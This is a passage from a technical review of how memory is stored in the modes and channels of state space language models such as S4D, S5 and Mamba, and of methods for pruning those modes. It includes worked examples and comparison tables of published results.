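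To explain primacy, Airlangga and colleagues multiplied together each mode's decay multipliers from the second token to the end of the list. They counted a channel as long-term memory if more than 70% of its modes kept at least 70% of their value over that span. These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17. They then took the three layers with the most such channels and set those channels' multipliers to zero during the first statement, which erases what the state held up to that point. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply, but doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect.

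This is causal evidence that slow channels carry information from early in the input. But the random control is weaker than it looks, because most random channels would have lost the first statement by the end anyway. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model, the effect was largest when the researchers relaxed both thresholds to 50% and intervened in three layers.

The criterion selects whole channels, and it tends to select those whose modes barely differ. For a channel with the sixteen starting rates to qualify, at least twelve modes must keep 70%, including the mode with rate 12. The slowest mode then keeps at least 97% and the fastest at least 62%, so the channel has no short-term modes over the length of the list. Its memory is long because its step size stays small, which slows all its modes together. Training can change the rates, but these results still suggest that different timescales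 are handled by different channels more than by different modes within a channel.

The recency effect is easier to explain, since recent inputs have had less time to decay. When the researchers inserted random words before the question, recall fell at every position. They also found a third effect: recall from the middle of the list was worse when every statement used the same verb. They attribute this to faster forgetting, which is less convincing because their measurements of step size on artificial sequences suggest that frequent repetition makes the steps smaller and forgetting slower.

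### Step sizes and human reading times

Yamamoto and colleagues compared Mamba's step size with the time people spend on each word. In their main dataset, 181 people read ten stories one word at a time, pressing a key for the next word. For every layer, the researchers averaged the step size over all channels and used the average to predict the reading times. The step size from the best layer of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba explained 22% of the variance. Surprisal from GPT-2, a standard predictor based on how unexpected each word is, explained 21%.

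The step size explains little beyond what other predictors do. When the model included word length, word frequency, position and GPT-2 surprisal, adding the step size from the best layer raised the explained variance by only about one percentage point, though the improvement was statistically significant. In a second dataset, which used eye tracking, the step size on its own explained at most 4% of the variance.

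In most layers the step size rises at the start of a sentence, so all the modes forget more there. Layers 16 and 17 of the 130-million-parameter model didn't follow this pattern and were the best predictors of reading times for the stories. Switching off either layer's state made the model much worse at repeating a six-digit number from several hundred tokens earlier. But so did switching off layers 0, 7 and 13, and Yamamoto and colleagues caution that such layers may be essential for processing text in general.

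None of this identifies individual modes, because all the modes in a channel share a step size. Each channel's weight in an average over channels is also partly arbitrary, because when the channel's steps are small, a factor can be moved between its A and Δ with almost no effect on the model.

### Selective writes and oscillations

The Laplace account assumes that every mode receives the same signal. A varying step size is compatible with this because it speeds up or slows down all of a channel's modes together. But Mamba's write map also changes from token to token and has a separate entry for each mode, so each mode holds a sample of the Laplace transform of a differently weighted input history.

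This undermines the method of dating an input by comparing modes. In the example with one input of 2 three tokens ago, suppose the write weights at that token were 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 1. The state is now (1.458, 0.5), and from the ratio we would infer an input of about 1.8 that arrived about 1.8 tokens ago. If the write weights were constant, a single correction would fix this. In a selective layer, the correction depends on when the input arrived, which is what we are trying to find.

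Mamba's grid of channels and modes also resembles a code that Sarkar and colleagues propose for working memory. Each unit's activity in that code is the product of a response to a stimulus and a response to elapsed time, so "what" and "when" can be read separately. The code requires every stimulus feature to have the same set of time courses. A Mamba-1 layer would meet this requirement if its write map were constant and its channels shared the same decay rates and step sizes. But each channel has its own step size, and training can give each channel its own decay rates.

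A mode with a complex continuous eigenvalue −1/2 + iω holds the Laplace transform of the past input at s = 1/2 − iω, so it measures how strongly the fading past oscillates at frequency ω. S4D-Lin starts all of a channel's modes with the same decay rate, so they initially respond to different frequencies but share the same time constant, which is 40 tokens at Δ = 0.05.

In S4D-Lin, a channel's fast and slow oscillations initially differ only in the kind of input they accumulate. A slow oscillation accumulates inputs that stay steady for many tokens, and a fast one accumulates inputs that alternate at its own frequency. This differs from Airlangga and colleagues' account of S4, which associates high frequencies with short-term memory and low frequencies with long-term memory.

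### HiPPO's coordinates are readable without being diagonal

HiPPO's coordinates interact, but each one is still a well-defined weighted sum of past inputs, as Goffinet and colleagues point out. The two-state HiPPO matrix from the chapter on equal decay rates, with rows (−1, 0) and (−√3, −2), shows how these coordinates relate to modes. Its eigenvalues are −1 and −2, so its modes hold F(1) and F(2). Its own coordinates are

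g₁ = F(1)

g₂ = √3(2F(2) − F(1))

The first coordinate, g₁, is a sum of past inputs that gives older inputs less weight, and the second, g₂, compares newer inputs with older ones. An input of age u enters g₂ with weight √3(2e^(−u) − 1)e^(−u), which is positive when u is below 0.69 and negative after that. At a step size of 0.05, the sign changes after about 14 tokens. If the input has been constant for a long time, g₂ is zero. Differentiating the formulas for g₁ and g₂ gives the HiPPO matrix, including the −√3 entry through which g₁ influences g₂.

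With more states, HiPPO's additional coordinates describe finer details of the past and combine more of the transform's samples F(1), F(2), F(3) and so on. The sixteen-state version has eigenvalues −1 to −16, which are Mamba-1's starting rates. So if the write weights were constant and nonzero, a newly initialized Mamba channel would hold the same information as a HiPPO memory, in different coordinates. The mode coordinates update independently, but it isn't obvious that they are easier to interpret.

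HiPPO's coordinates have these meanings only while A and B keep their prescribed values, so Goffinet and colleagues leave both fixed and train the parts around them. One version, Salience HiPPO, learns a signal that speeds up the memory for important inputs. It reached 100% accuracy on a task that requires copying certain tokens and ignoring the rest, compared with 81% for a single-layer S4D of about the same size. It did worse than Mamba at predicting ordinary text one character at a time, with a perplexity of 7.52 compared with Mamba's 5.54.

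## Can modes be removed one at a time?

If every mode were a separate memory, deleting one would remove that memory from the layer and leave the rest intact. Researchers have deleted modes from trained S4D, S5 and LRU layers, mostly to make the models smaller and faster, and they often find that they can remove many modes with little loss in performance. This could mean that modes are separable, or only that the state is larger than the task needs.

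### Deleting modes and deleting directions

Modal truncation removes a mode together with its write and read weights and leaves the other modes unchanged. The output of a time-invariant diagonal layer is the sum of its modes' contributions, so removing a mode subtracts exactly its contribution. For example, suppose a layer has two modes with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, and all write and read weights equal 1. Deleting the faster-decaying mode changes the impulse response from 0.9^k + 0.5^k to 0.9^k. Under a constant input of 1, the output settles at 10 instead of 12.

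Balanced truncation first changes to the balanced basis described earlier and then deletes coordinates. The two Gramians that define this basis are sums over k from 0 to infinity:

P = Σ A^k B Bᵀ (Aᵀ)^k

Q = Σ (Aᵀ)^k Cᵀ C A^k

The controllability Gramian, P, is the covariance matrix of the hidden state when the inputs are random, uncorrelated and of variance 1. The observability Gramian, Q, gives the sum of the layer's squared outputs, hᵀQh, when it starts in state h and receives no further input.

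For a diagonal layer with one input and one output, the entries of P are b_i b_j/(1 − λ_i λ_j), where the b_i are the write weights. Q has the same form, with read weights in place of write weights. In the example, both matrices have rows (5.26, 1.82) and (1.82, 1.33). The off-diagonal entry, 1.82, measures how much the two modes overlap. Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, point out that a block-diagonal transition matrix doesn't make the Gramians block-diagonal, because the Gramians also depend on how the blocks combine.

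A change of basis T turns P into TPTᵀ and Q into (T⁻¹)ᵀQT⁻¹. Their product becomes T(PQ)T⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as PQ. The square roots of these eigenvalues are the Hankel singular values, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest. In the example they are 5.98 and 0.62, the diagonal entries found earlier for the balanced form.

Keeping the first r balanced coordinates gives a smaller layer with a guaranteed error bound:

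peak gain of the error ≤ 2(σ_{r+1} + … + σ_N)

The peak gain is the largest factor by which a system can amplify a signal, where a signal's size is the square root of the sum of its squared values. In the example, the bound for r = 1 is 1.24. The reduced layer has the impulse response 1.68 × 0.847^k. Under a constant input it settles at 10.96, an error of 1.04, which is about half the error of modal truncation. No layer with r modes, in any basis, can have an error whose peak gain is below the Hankel singular value σ_{r+1}.

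The remaining eigenvalue, 0.847, is neither of the original two. When more than one coordinate remains, the reduced transition matrix usually isn't diagonal. *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models* (Gwak, Moon and colleagues, 2024) does not use balanced truncation for this reason. But *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models* (Forgione, Mejari and Piga, 2024) diagonalizes the reduced matrix again, which gives a smaller diagonal layer with new modes rather than a subset of the original ones.

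### Two modes that act as one

An earlier example paired two modes with nearly equal decay rates, whose contributions had opposite signs and almost cancelled. Scaled down by a factor of ten, their contributions to a layer's impulse response are 10 × 0.95^k and −10 × 0.94^k, and the sum never exceeds 0.69.

| Deleted | Response right after an input of 1 | Largest error in the impulse response | Long-run output under a constant input of 1 |
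| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| 0.94 mode | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.95 mode | −10 | 10 | −167 |
| Both | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

Deleting either mode alone severely distorts the layer's output, but deleting both has little effect if the rest of the layer responds much more strongly than the pair does. Their different eigenvalues identify both modes uniquely, but neither has a function of its own that a researcher could find by removing it.

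A score computed for each mode separately doesn't show this. One such score, the mode's peak gain |cb|/(1 − |λ|), is 200 for the first mode and 167 for the second, but the pair's peak gain is only 33. Another is the energy of the mode's impulse response (the sum of its squared values), which equals |cb|²/(1 − |λ|²). The two modes have energies of 1,026 and 859, but the pair's energy is 15.6 because squaring the sum of their responses adds a cross term of −1,869. The Hankel singular values, 20.4 and 3.8, are much closer to the pair's real effect because the Gramians include the overlap between the modes.

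Ignoring cross terms can also make the effect of a deletion look too small. Gwak and colleagues derive a bound by adding the squared peak gains of the deleted modes. For the modes with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, the squared gains are 100 and 4, a total of 104. Deleting both removes a response with a peak gain of 12, or 144 when squared, so the bound fails. *AIRE-Prune* (Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) adds energies in the same way but describes the sum as an approximation. It also gives a valid worst-case bound that adds the gains without squaring them.

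The approximation is good when modes overlap little. If two oscillating modes both shrink by 5% per token, they overlap about a fifth as much when their angles differ by 30° per token as when their angles are equal. S4D spreads out its modes' starting frequencies, which therefore helps make their contributions additive. In S5 and the LRU, different write or read directions can also reduce the overlap. Real modes with similar decay rates in a single channel differ in neither angle nor direction, so they overlap heavily.

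### Pruning trained layers mode by mode

Gwak and colleagues' method, LAST, scores each mode by its squared peak gain. To make modes in different layers comparable, it divides each score by the sum of all scores in the same layer that are at least as high. It then deletes the lowest-scoring modes across the whole model, without retraining. AIRE-Prune follows the same procedure but uses energy instead of squared peak gain.

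LAST favors slow modes much more than AIRE-Prune does. If two modes have equal products of write and read weights but eigenvalues of 0.999 and 0.9, the slower one scores 10,000 times higher under LAST and 95 times higher under AIRE-Prune. Padhy and colleagues argue that peak gain is too cautious because ordinary inputs rarely excite a mode at its worst frequency.

Both papers tested S5 on the six tasks of the Long Range Arena. The accuracy losses are in percentage points:

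| Task | Modes per layer | LAST: removed | LAST: loss | AIRE-Prune: removed | AIRE-Prune: loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ListOps (nested arithmetic) | 16 | 0% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Text (film reviews) | 192 | 60% | 0.36 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Retrieval (linked documents) | 256 | 50% | 0.78 | 50% | 1.09 |
| Image (classification by pixel) | 384 | 30% | 0.96 | 65% | 0 |
| Pathfinder (connected points) | 256 | 30% | 0.70 | 80% | 0 |
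| Path-X (longer Pathfinder) | 256 | 30% | 0.46 | 70% | 0 |

On average, AIRE-Prune removed 60.8% of the modes with a loss of 0.29 points. Over a wider set of ten tasks, LAST removed 33% of S5's modes with a loss of 0.52 points and 25% of S4D's with a loss of 0.32. For each task, Gwak and colleagues chose the largest cut they had tested with which LAST lost less than one point, then applied the same cut to competing methods. This favours LAST in the comparison but doesn't affect the finding that such cuts are possible.

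AIRE-Prune's results need independent confirmation. On four tasks, the pruned model's accuracy equals the full model's to two decimals, even with 80% of the modes removed. Such exact agreement would be unusual, and the full-model figures match those in Gwak and colleagues' earlier table. The paper also applies the method to Mamba, but its energy formula assumes constant multipliers, which a selective model doesn't have.

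Modes are not interchangeable. When Gwak and colleagues deleted the same share of S5's modes at random, accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 points. It also matters which layers the modes are removed from. On Pathfinder, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, S5 scored 94.5% when pruned with LAST, which normalizes peak-gain scores within each layer, and 57.2% when pruned with the same scores without normalization.

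Still, these experiments provide little evidence about separability, because they delete the modes that contribute least. Removing a mode with a tiny peak gain changes the layer's output only slightly, however the other modes combine. The cancelling pair would have two of the highest scores in most layers, so both methods would keep it. The modes left after pruning could all depend on one another in this way. A direct test would remove high-scoring modes one at a time and check whether each removal damages a specific ability.

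Several results suggest that the models have more modes than they need. On ListOps, where S5 starts with only 16 modes per layer, LAST couldn't remove even 10% of them without a large loss of accuracy. The other tasks start with at least 192 modes. Padhy and colleagues also find that, at high pruning ratios on Pathfinder and Path-X, their method can remove every mode in some layers. If a model can do without every mode in a layer, the small effect of deleting them is weak evidence about whether they had separate functions.

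Gwak and colleagues could remove a smaller share of modes from S4D than from S5, even though S4D has far more modes in total. They suggest this is because each S4D mode belongs to one channel and so has a more definite role, but they don't test this explanation.

The deleted modes tended to decay quickly or oscillate rapidly, partly because the score tends to be low for such modes. This pattern alone therefore doesn't show that the tasks need only slow memories. A fast decay makes 1 − |λ| large, which lowers the peak gain. Discretization also divides a mode's write weight by its continuous eigenvalue, so a very high frequency makes the effective write weight small. Some trained modes had frequencies above 1,000, which leaves at most 0.2% of the original write weight.

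### Training a layer to be compressible

Schwerdtner and colleagues add the sum of all Hankel singular values to the training loss. This encourages the model to concentrate its behaviour in a few balanced directions. After training, they apply balanced truncation, keep the same share of that sum in every layer and diagonalize the result, again without retraining. The table compares this with balanced truncation of models trained without the penalty, and with LAST's results on the S5 models of Gwak and colleagues. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

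| Method | Images, 60% removed | Images, 80% | Digits, 60% | Digits, 80% | Reviews, 60% | Reviews, 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty, balanced truncation | 81.8 | 81.4 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 87.0 |
| No penalty, balanced truncation | 71.3 | 21.1 | 91.3 | 11.1 | 71.5 | 51.3 |
| LAST | 62.9 | 17.4 | 95.1 | 62.4 | 88.5 | 80.3 |

With the penalty, removing 80% of the state had little effect on these three tasks. The penalty helped less on harder tasks. On Path-X, accuracy was 87.7% with 60% of the state removed but 54.0%, close to guessing, with 80% removed. The paper's tables are inconsistent for cuts of 90%, with accuracy on images listed as 51.1% in one place and 27.7% in another, so the smaller cuts are better evidence.

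The penalized models also start from a lower accuracy on images, about 82%, than the full S5 model in Gwak and colleagues' tests, which reached 87.3%. Part of that gap may be because the penalized models read each image in only one direction, while that S5 model reads it in both.

Without the penalty, the Hankel singular values on the image task decayed slowly, so a much smaller layer couldn't closely reproduce the original layer's behaviour in any basis. If AIRE-Prune's result on images is correct, the classifier must stay accurate despite large changes in what its layers compute. That result is more surprising because LAST scored 62.9% on the same task with 60% of the modes removed, and the two methods both delete native modes and differ only in how they rank them.

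Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, shrink the state during training. Their method, CompreSSM, pauses training at intervals early on and computes each layer's Hankel singular values. It then finds the smallest number of directions whose values add up to at least a chosen share of the total. If the reduction is large enough, it balances, truncates and diagonalizes the layer before resuming training. The model can therefore adapt to each cut, unlike in LAST, AIRE-Prune or Schwerdtner and colleagues' method. A more cautious version removes about 10% at a time and restores the previous checkpoint if validation performance gets worse.

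Removing directions early in training makes sense only if those that matter little at first continue to matter little. Chahine and colleagues prove that each Hankel singular value changes by a limited amount per training step, but they can't prove that the values stay in the same order. In an LRU block with a state of size 8, trained to recognize digits, the order rarely changed over 25,000 steps, and the combined share of the smallest values soon stabilized.

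Models that start large and shrink reportedly perform better than models trained at the small size throughout. A large state may therefore help the model learn a solution that needs only a small one, which would explain why so much of a trained state can be removed. Each reduction in state size also mixes the old modes into new ones, so a mode in the finished model may not correspond to any single original mode.

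### Modal and balanced truncation on the same model

One way to test the choice of basis is to compress a trained model to the same size twice, once by removing modes and once by balanced truncation. If balanced truncation preserves more of the model's performance, the useful directions are combinations of modes. BASS found such an advantage for rotated directions in Mamba-2, but Mamba-2's modes share a decay rate, so S4D, S5 and the LRU need to be tested separately.

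Few papers directly compare truncation in the native basis with balanced truncation. Gwak et al. and Padhy et al. compare different ways of ranking modes, all in the native basis. Schwerdtner et al. compare balanced truncation with LAST, but on separately trained models with different parameterizations. Without the penalty, balanced truncation did better on images and worse on digits and reviews, so their table doesn't establish an advantage for either basis. *Laughing Hyena Distillery* (2023) applies modal truncation to the diagonal layers of the language model H3 and balanced truncation to its shift layers, so it doesn't compare the two methods on the same layers.

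Outside neural networks, *On Controller Reduction in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control with Performance Bounds* (2022) compares balanced truncation with modal truncation on small random control systems, removing one state from each system. Balanced truncation usually left the control cost almost unchanged. Modal truncation's results varied more but were sometimes better, so the paper recommends that engineers consider both.

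Forgione and colleagues made the direct comparison for the LRU. They trained six-layer models with 100 modes per layer to predict the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft from the force that a shaker applied to its wing. One model had no penalty, one had a penalty on the sizes of the eigenvalues, and one had a penalty on the Hankel singular values. They then counted how many of the 100 modes or directions they could remove from every layer, without retraining, before the average fit on test data fell by 1%.

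They also tried a gentler removal, which replaces a mode with a direct connection from the current input to the output. The connection has strength cb/(1 − λ), so the response to a constant input stays the same. Balanced directions allow a similar replacement.

| Penalty during training | Balanced, deleted | Balanced, replaced | Modal, deleted | Modal, replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28 | 43 | 3 | 35 |
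| Eigenvalue sizes | 56 | 73 | 0 | 91 |
| Hankel singular values | 89 | 91 | 18 | 76 |

In the model without a penalty, the researchers could delete 28 balanced directions but only 3 modes. This exaggerates the effect of the basis, because they deleted the fastest modes first and ignored their write and read weights, even though a fast mode with large weights can matter a great deal. Ranking the modes by peak gain or energy would have been fairer. When they replaced directions or modes instead of deleting them, the gap shrank to 43 directions against 35 modes. The remaining gap suggests that some useful directions combine several modes, but the evidence comes from one trained model and one dataset.

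The penalty on eigenvalue sizes produced the oddest result, with no modes that could be deleted and 91 that could be replaced by a direct connection from input to output. The penalty had pushed many eigenvalues towards zero, so these 91 modes held little more than the current input. The model still used that input, which is why the modes couldn't be deleted, but a direct connection can pass it on without any state.

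The penalties also changed which basis was easier to compress. With replacement, the model with penalized eigenvalues could lose 91 modes but only 73 balanced directions, while the model with penalized Hankel singular values could lose 76 modes and 91 balanced directions. All three models had the same diagonal architecture and fitted the data about equally well, so how easily modes can be removed depends on training as well as on the layer's diagonal form.

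## Does a Mamba mode do the same job in every text?

In S4D, S5 and the LRU, a mode turns inputs into outputs by the same rule for every sequence, so deleting it always removes the same part of the layer's response. Mamba recomputes its write and read maps at every token. A mode could therefore supply most of a channel's output in one text and almost none in another, even though its entry in A never changes.

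In a single-author 2026 preprint, Bhattacharya measured how much this happens in eight public models: five Mamba-1 models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon Mamba, and two Mamba-2 models.

### One term for each mode

After reading the state of a Mamba-1 channel, the layer multiplies the result by a gate g_t, a number computed from the current token. The modes never mix during the update, so the channel's output is a sum with one term per mode:

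m_t[n] = g_t C_t[n] h_t[n]

y_t = m_t[1] + … + m_t[N] + f_t

The last term, f_t, is the part of the current input that bypasses the state. Deleting a set S of modes means leaving their terms out of the sum. The squared error over a stretch of text is then

Σ_t (Σ_{n in S} m_t[n])² = the sum of G_ij over all i and j in S, where G_ij = Σ_t m_t[i] m_t[j].

A diagonal entry G_ii is the energy of mode i in that text, and an off-diagonal entry measures how much two modes reinforce or cancel each other. For 16 modes, G has 136 distinct entries, which are enough to compute the exact error from deleting any of the 65,536 possible sets of modes without running the model again.

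In the first worked example, the inputs were 1, 0 and 2 and the read weights were 1 and −1. With the gate set to 1, the first mode contributes 1, 0.9 and 2.81, and the second contributes −1, −0.5 and −2.25. The diagonal entries of G are 9.71 and 6.31, and the off-diagonal entry is −7.77. Deleting the first mode gives an error of 9.71, and deleting the second gives 6.31. Deleting both gives only 0.47 because the error then includes the negative off-diagonal entry twice.

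Unlike the Gramians, each G describes what the layer did on one text. When Bhattacharya removed modes from running layers in 4,464 configurations, the resulting errors typically matched the predictions from G to about one part in a million.

This precision holds only within one layer. Deleting a mode also changes the inputs to every later layer, so measuring the effect on the model's predictions requires running the whole model.

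### Why the split stops at Mamba-2's normalization

Mamba-2 adds an RMS normalization step after the gate, applied to groups of channels. Dao and Gu report that this step helps keep training stable at larger scales, and in a small test it lowered perplexity from 11.66 to 11.49.

Suppose two channels have gated outputs of 3 and 4, and the 3 is the sum of contributions of 2 and 1 from two modes. The root mean square is 3.54, so the normalized outputs are 0.85 and 1.13. Deleting the mode that contributes 2 leaves 1 and 4, which normalize to 0.34 and 1.37. The second channel's normalized output rises although none of its modes changed.

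*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) expresses this normalization as multiplication by a diagonal matrix computed from the data. For a given text, the modes' terms still add up to the layer's output after each is multiplied by that matrix. But a deletion changes the matrix, so G no longer predicts the error. For Mamba-2, Bhattacharya's split is therefore exact only up to the normalization.

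Falcon Mamba doesn't have this problem because it normalizes B, C and the step size, and no later step in the layer couples the modes. Zuo and colleagues found that this made training more stable than normalizing just before the layer's final projection. But deleting a mode by zeroing the weights that produce its entries in B and C would still make the normalization rescale the other 15 entries of each map. Bhattacharya avoids this by computing both maps in full and leaving out only the mode's term in the output.

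### The important modes change with the text

Bhattacharya took 96 windows of 1,024 tokens, split equally among English prose, code and technical text, and compared two ways of choosing which half of the modes to keep. The first method ranks the modes by their average energy on half of the windows and keeps the same set for all the others. The second ranks them separately in each test window by their energy there. The ratio ρ is the second method's error divided by the first's, and it is close to 1 if the same modes matter in every window.

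For example, a model could have two modes with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, each with a read weight of 1. If texts A and B each contain a single input of 1, the write map for that input could be (1, 0.2) in text A and (0.2, 1) in text B.

| | Energy of the 0.9 mode | Energy of the 0.5 mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text A | 5.26 | 0.05 |
| Text B | 0.21 | 1.33 |

The decay rates are the same in both texts. If we can keep only one mode for both, the 0.9 mode is the better choice on average. We then lose 0.05 in text A and 1.33 in text B. Choosing a mode separately for each text reduces the loss in text B to 0.21. The error is the square root of the total loss, which is 1.18 with one shared mode and 0.51 with separate choices, so ρ is 0.44.

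At the most affected layer of each trained model, ρ was between 0.44 and 0.57, and the fixed set's error was roughly twice that of the set chosen for the window. Many layers changed much less. In the Mamba-1 models with up to 790 million parameters, the strongest changes were in layers 60% to 75% of the way through the network, and the last layers hardly changed. In the affected layers, five to eight modes carried most of a channel's energy, compared with about two at either end of the network.

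This ratio favours the second method, because that method selects modes using the same text used to score it. If we ignore the off-diagonal entries of G, it cannot do worse than the fixed set, so random variation alone would push ρ below 1. Ranking by average energy also may not find the best fixed set.

A more direct measure is how many modes two windows share among the top half of each window's modes. Bhattacharya's figures for the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 imply that windows from different kinds of text share about 6.6 of their top 8 modes in a typical layer, so most of the set stays the same. The two halves of a single window share about 7.0, and two random sets would share 4. Bhattacharya had set a threshold in advance that turnover between kinds of text should be at least 1.5 times the turnover within one kind, but the pilot ratio was 1.28. Turnover between kinds was higher in all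 368 layers of the eight models, so the difference seems real, but it is small.

### The write map causes most of the change

To find the cause, Bhattacharya recomputed each layer's contributions with one of the three input-dependent quantities held at its average value. The table gives the resulting ratios. They are medians over the four most affected layers for Mamba-1, and over all layers for Mamba-2:

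| Held at its average | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write map B_t | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Read map C_t | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Step size Δ_t | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

With B_t frozen, choosing the modes again for every window gains only about 4%. This suggests that the selection's built-in advantage is small, since it is also present in this test. Rescaling the frozen layer to its original output energy left the ratio nearly unchanged, so a weaker signal doesn't explain the result.

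Freezing the step size has almost no effect. The step size multiplies the writes to all of a channel's modes by the same factor, so it can favour one mode over another only indirectly, through their different decay rates or by weighting some tokens more than others.

Bhattacharya calls B_t "largely sufficient" to produce the effect, which seems too strong. When only B_t varied and both other quantities were frozen, the ratio was 0.87, which recovers about a third of the distance from 0.96 back to 0.70. The read map appears to matter mainly in combination with the write map. Letting C_t vary does little when B_t is frozen, but freezing C_t removes about half of the effect when B_t varies. This makes sense because a mode's contribution is the product of what earlier tokens wrote and how strongly the current token reads it.

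A mode's decay parameter doesn't determine its role. The parameter stays fixed after training, but the mode's content and importance depend on what the layer writes into it from the text and how the layer reads it. We can't tell from a mode's slow decay whether the output will depend on it in the next paragraph of the text.

The slow modes are the least predictable. Bhattacharya estimated each mode's time constant from its average step size, then scored its instability as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of windows in which the mode is in the top half. Fast modes scored about 0.28, equivalent to a mode being in the same half in 92% of windows. The slowest tenth scored 0.78, equivalent to 73%. Slow modes also tend to have much more energy, so their changes affect the output more.

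Bhattacharya's explanation is that a slow mode accumulates input over a long stretch of context. Sampling may also contribute, because a mode with a time constant of 100 tokens can replace its contents only about ten times in a 1,024-token window. Its measured energy would therefore vary between windows even if the texts were similar.

### Choosing modes for each window

The next test was whether a model makes better predictions if the choice of modes follows the text. Bhattacharya deleted half the modes throughout each model and measured perplexity on new windows:

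| Modes kept | Mamba-1, 130M | Falcon Mamba, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 12.38 | 4.48 |
| Fixed half, by average energy | 14.16 | 4.82 |
| Fixed half, by write and read strength | 14.52 | 4.96 |
| Fixed half, adapted from LAST | 25.78 | 5.27 |
| Half chosen for each window | 11.84 | 4.44 |

The last row does better than the full model with only half the state because the method chooses which modes to keep using the tokens the model then has to predict. Falcon Mamba has 64 layers with 8,192 channels each, so the method makes over 500,000 of these choices for every window, each selecting 8 modes out of 16. It also needs a complete first pass with all the modes, so it saves no computation.

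Bhattacharya therefore treats the last row as an upper bound on how much a selection that follows the text could gain over a fixed one. It isn't a strict bound, because a selection that also used the off-diagonal entries of G might do better. In a fairer test, the selection used the first half of each window and the model was scored on the second half. The 130-million-parameter model's perplexity was then 11.69, compared with 12.19 for the fixed set, 10.14 for the set chosen with the answers and 10.37 for the full model. Selecting from the first half therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible gain, and unlike the set chosen with the answers, it didn't beat the full model.

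Knowing the type of text helps even less. Keeping one set of modes for prose, one for code and one for technical text captured only 2% to 6% of the gain. A simple linear classifier could identify the type from a layer's mode energies with 99.7% accuracy, but most of the changes in which modes matter happen within a text, over a few hundred tokens. Labelling some modes "code modes" and others "prose modes" because of the classifier's accuracy would therefore be misleading.

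How much accuracy a model loses with a fixed set of modes also depends on the task. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage from its wider context, keeping a fixed half of the modes lowered a 790-million-parameter model's accuracy from 63% to 41%. Choosing the modes separately for each passage, again with the answers visible, recovered 86% of that loss. On PIQA and ARC Easy, two question-answering benchmarks that don't require long memory, deleting half the modes made almost no difference with either method of selection.

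### Pruning methods that keep one fixed set

Practical pruning methods choose modes in advance. *PerfMamba* describes a method that ranks the modes of a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 by average step size and removes those with the smallest. Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026) object in *GHOST* that such methods can't distinguish the modes within a head, because they all share one step size. Bhattacharya's freezing experiment suggests the same. In a related test on the smallest Mamba-1 model, keeping half the modes according to step-size activity raised perplexity from 12.4 to 52.5, while keeping a random half raised it to 127.

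Removing up to 30% of the modes with the PerfMamba method reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7% on four benchmarks. The headline results, a 1.14-fold speedup and 11.5% less memory, come from removing 90% of the modes, which reduced accuracy on ARC Easy from 57% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. For texts of the same length, removing 30% gave a 1.06-fold speedup and a 3.8% reduction in memory.

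GHOST uses a better-founded score. For each Mamba-2 mode, Menezes and Kyrillidis multiply the squared state by the squared read weight, then sum over 128 samples of Wikipedia text and all the heads that share the mode's write and read maps. Apart from the gate, this sum is the mode's diagonal entry in G. The score leaves out the off-diagonal entries, so in the worked example it would give an error of 16 for deleting both modes instead of 0.47. GHOST prunes one layer at a time and recalculates the next layer's inputs after each cut.

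Removing half the modes raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 25.85 to 29.06 for the smallest of five models and from 11.46 to 12.14 for the largest. Menezes and Kyrillidis also compared the size of each mode's write and read weights with its measured activity, for all 6,144 modes in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and found no positive correlation. The size of a mode's weights is therefore as poor a guide to its importance as its decay rate.

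Menezes and Kyrillidis give only weak evidence for their suggestion that GHOST finds modes that are fundamentally important to the model's operation, not just important for English prose. If correct, the suggestion would count against Bhattacharya's findings. They chose the modes using Wikipedia text, then tested the model on programming problems and school mathematics. Even the full model could barely do either task, so we can't tell from the scores whether pruning damaged its abilities. Its score on the programming problems fell from 6.7% to 5.5% after pruning, a difference of two problems out of 164. On the four-option mathematics questions, the full model scored 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and the pruned model scored 26%.

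How GHOST compares with simpler rankings is in dispute. Bhattacharya ran the released code on two Mamba-2 models, with half the modes removed:

| Modes kept | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 12.30 | 8.07 |
| Fixed half, by average energy | 13.58 | 8.53 |
| GHOST, own calibration text | 13.98 | 8.77 |
| GHOST, Bhattacharya's calibration text | 13.86 | 8.71 |
| Half chosen for each window | 11.00 | 7.33 |

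GHOST did slightly worse than plain energy ranking, even when both used the same text to choose modes. This may not be a fair test of the scores. GHOST must remove a mode from every head in a group at once, whereas Bhattacharya's Mamba-1 experiments choose modes separately for each channel. If the Mamba-2 ranking worked the same way, it could select modes much more finely than GHOST. In tests by Shang and colleagues, GHOST and the control score performed almost equally at this level of pruning.

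Bhattacharya also found that the released GHOST code prunes nothing, and gives no warning, on machines with Mamba's optimized GPU routines installed. The code collects its statistics from a slower reference version of the model, which the optimized routines bypass. Anyone who missed this could conclude that pruning half the state does not affect perplexity. When Bhattacharya forced the code to use the reference version, the perplexity increases on Wikipedia text closely matched those Menezes and Kyrillidis reported.

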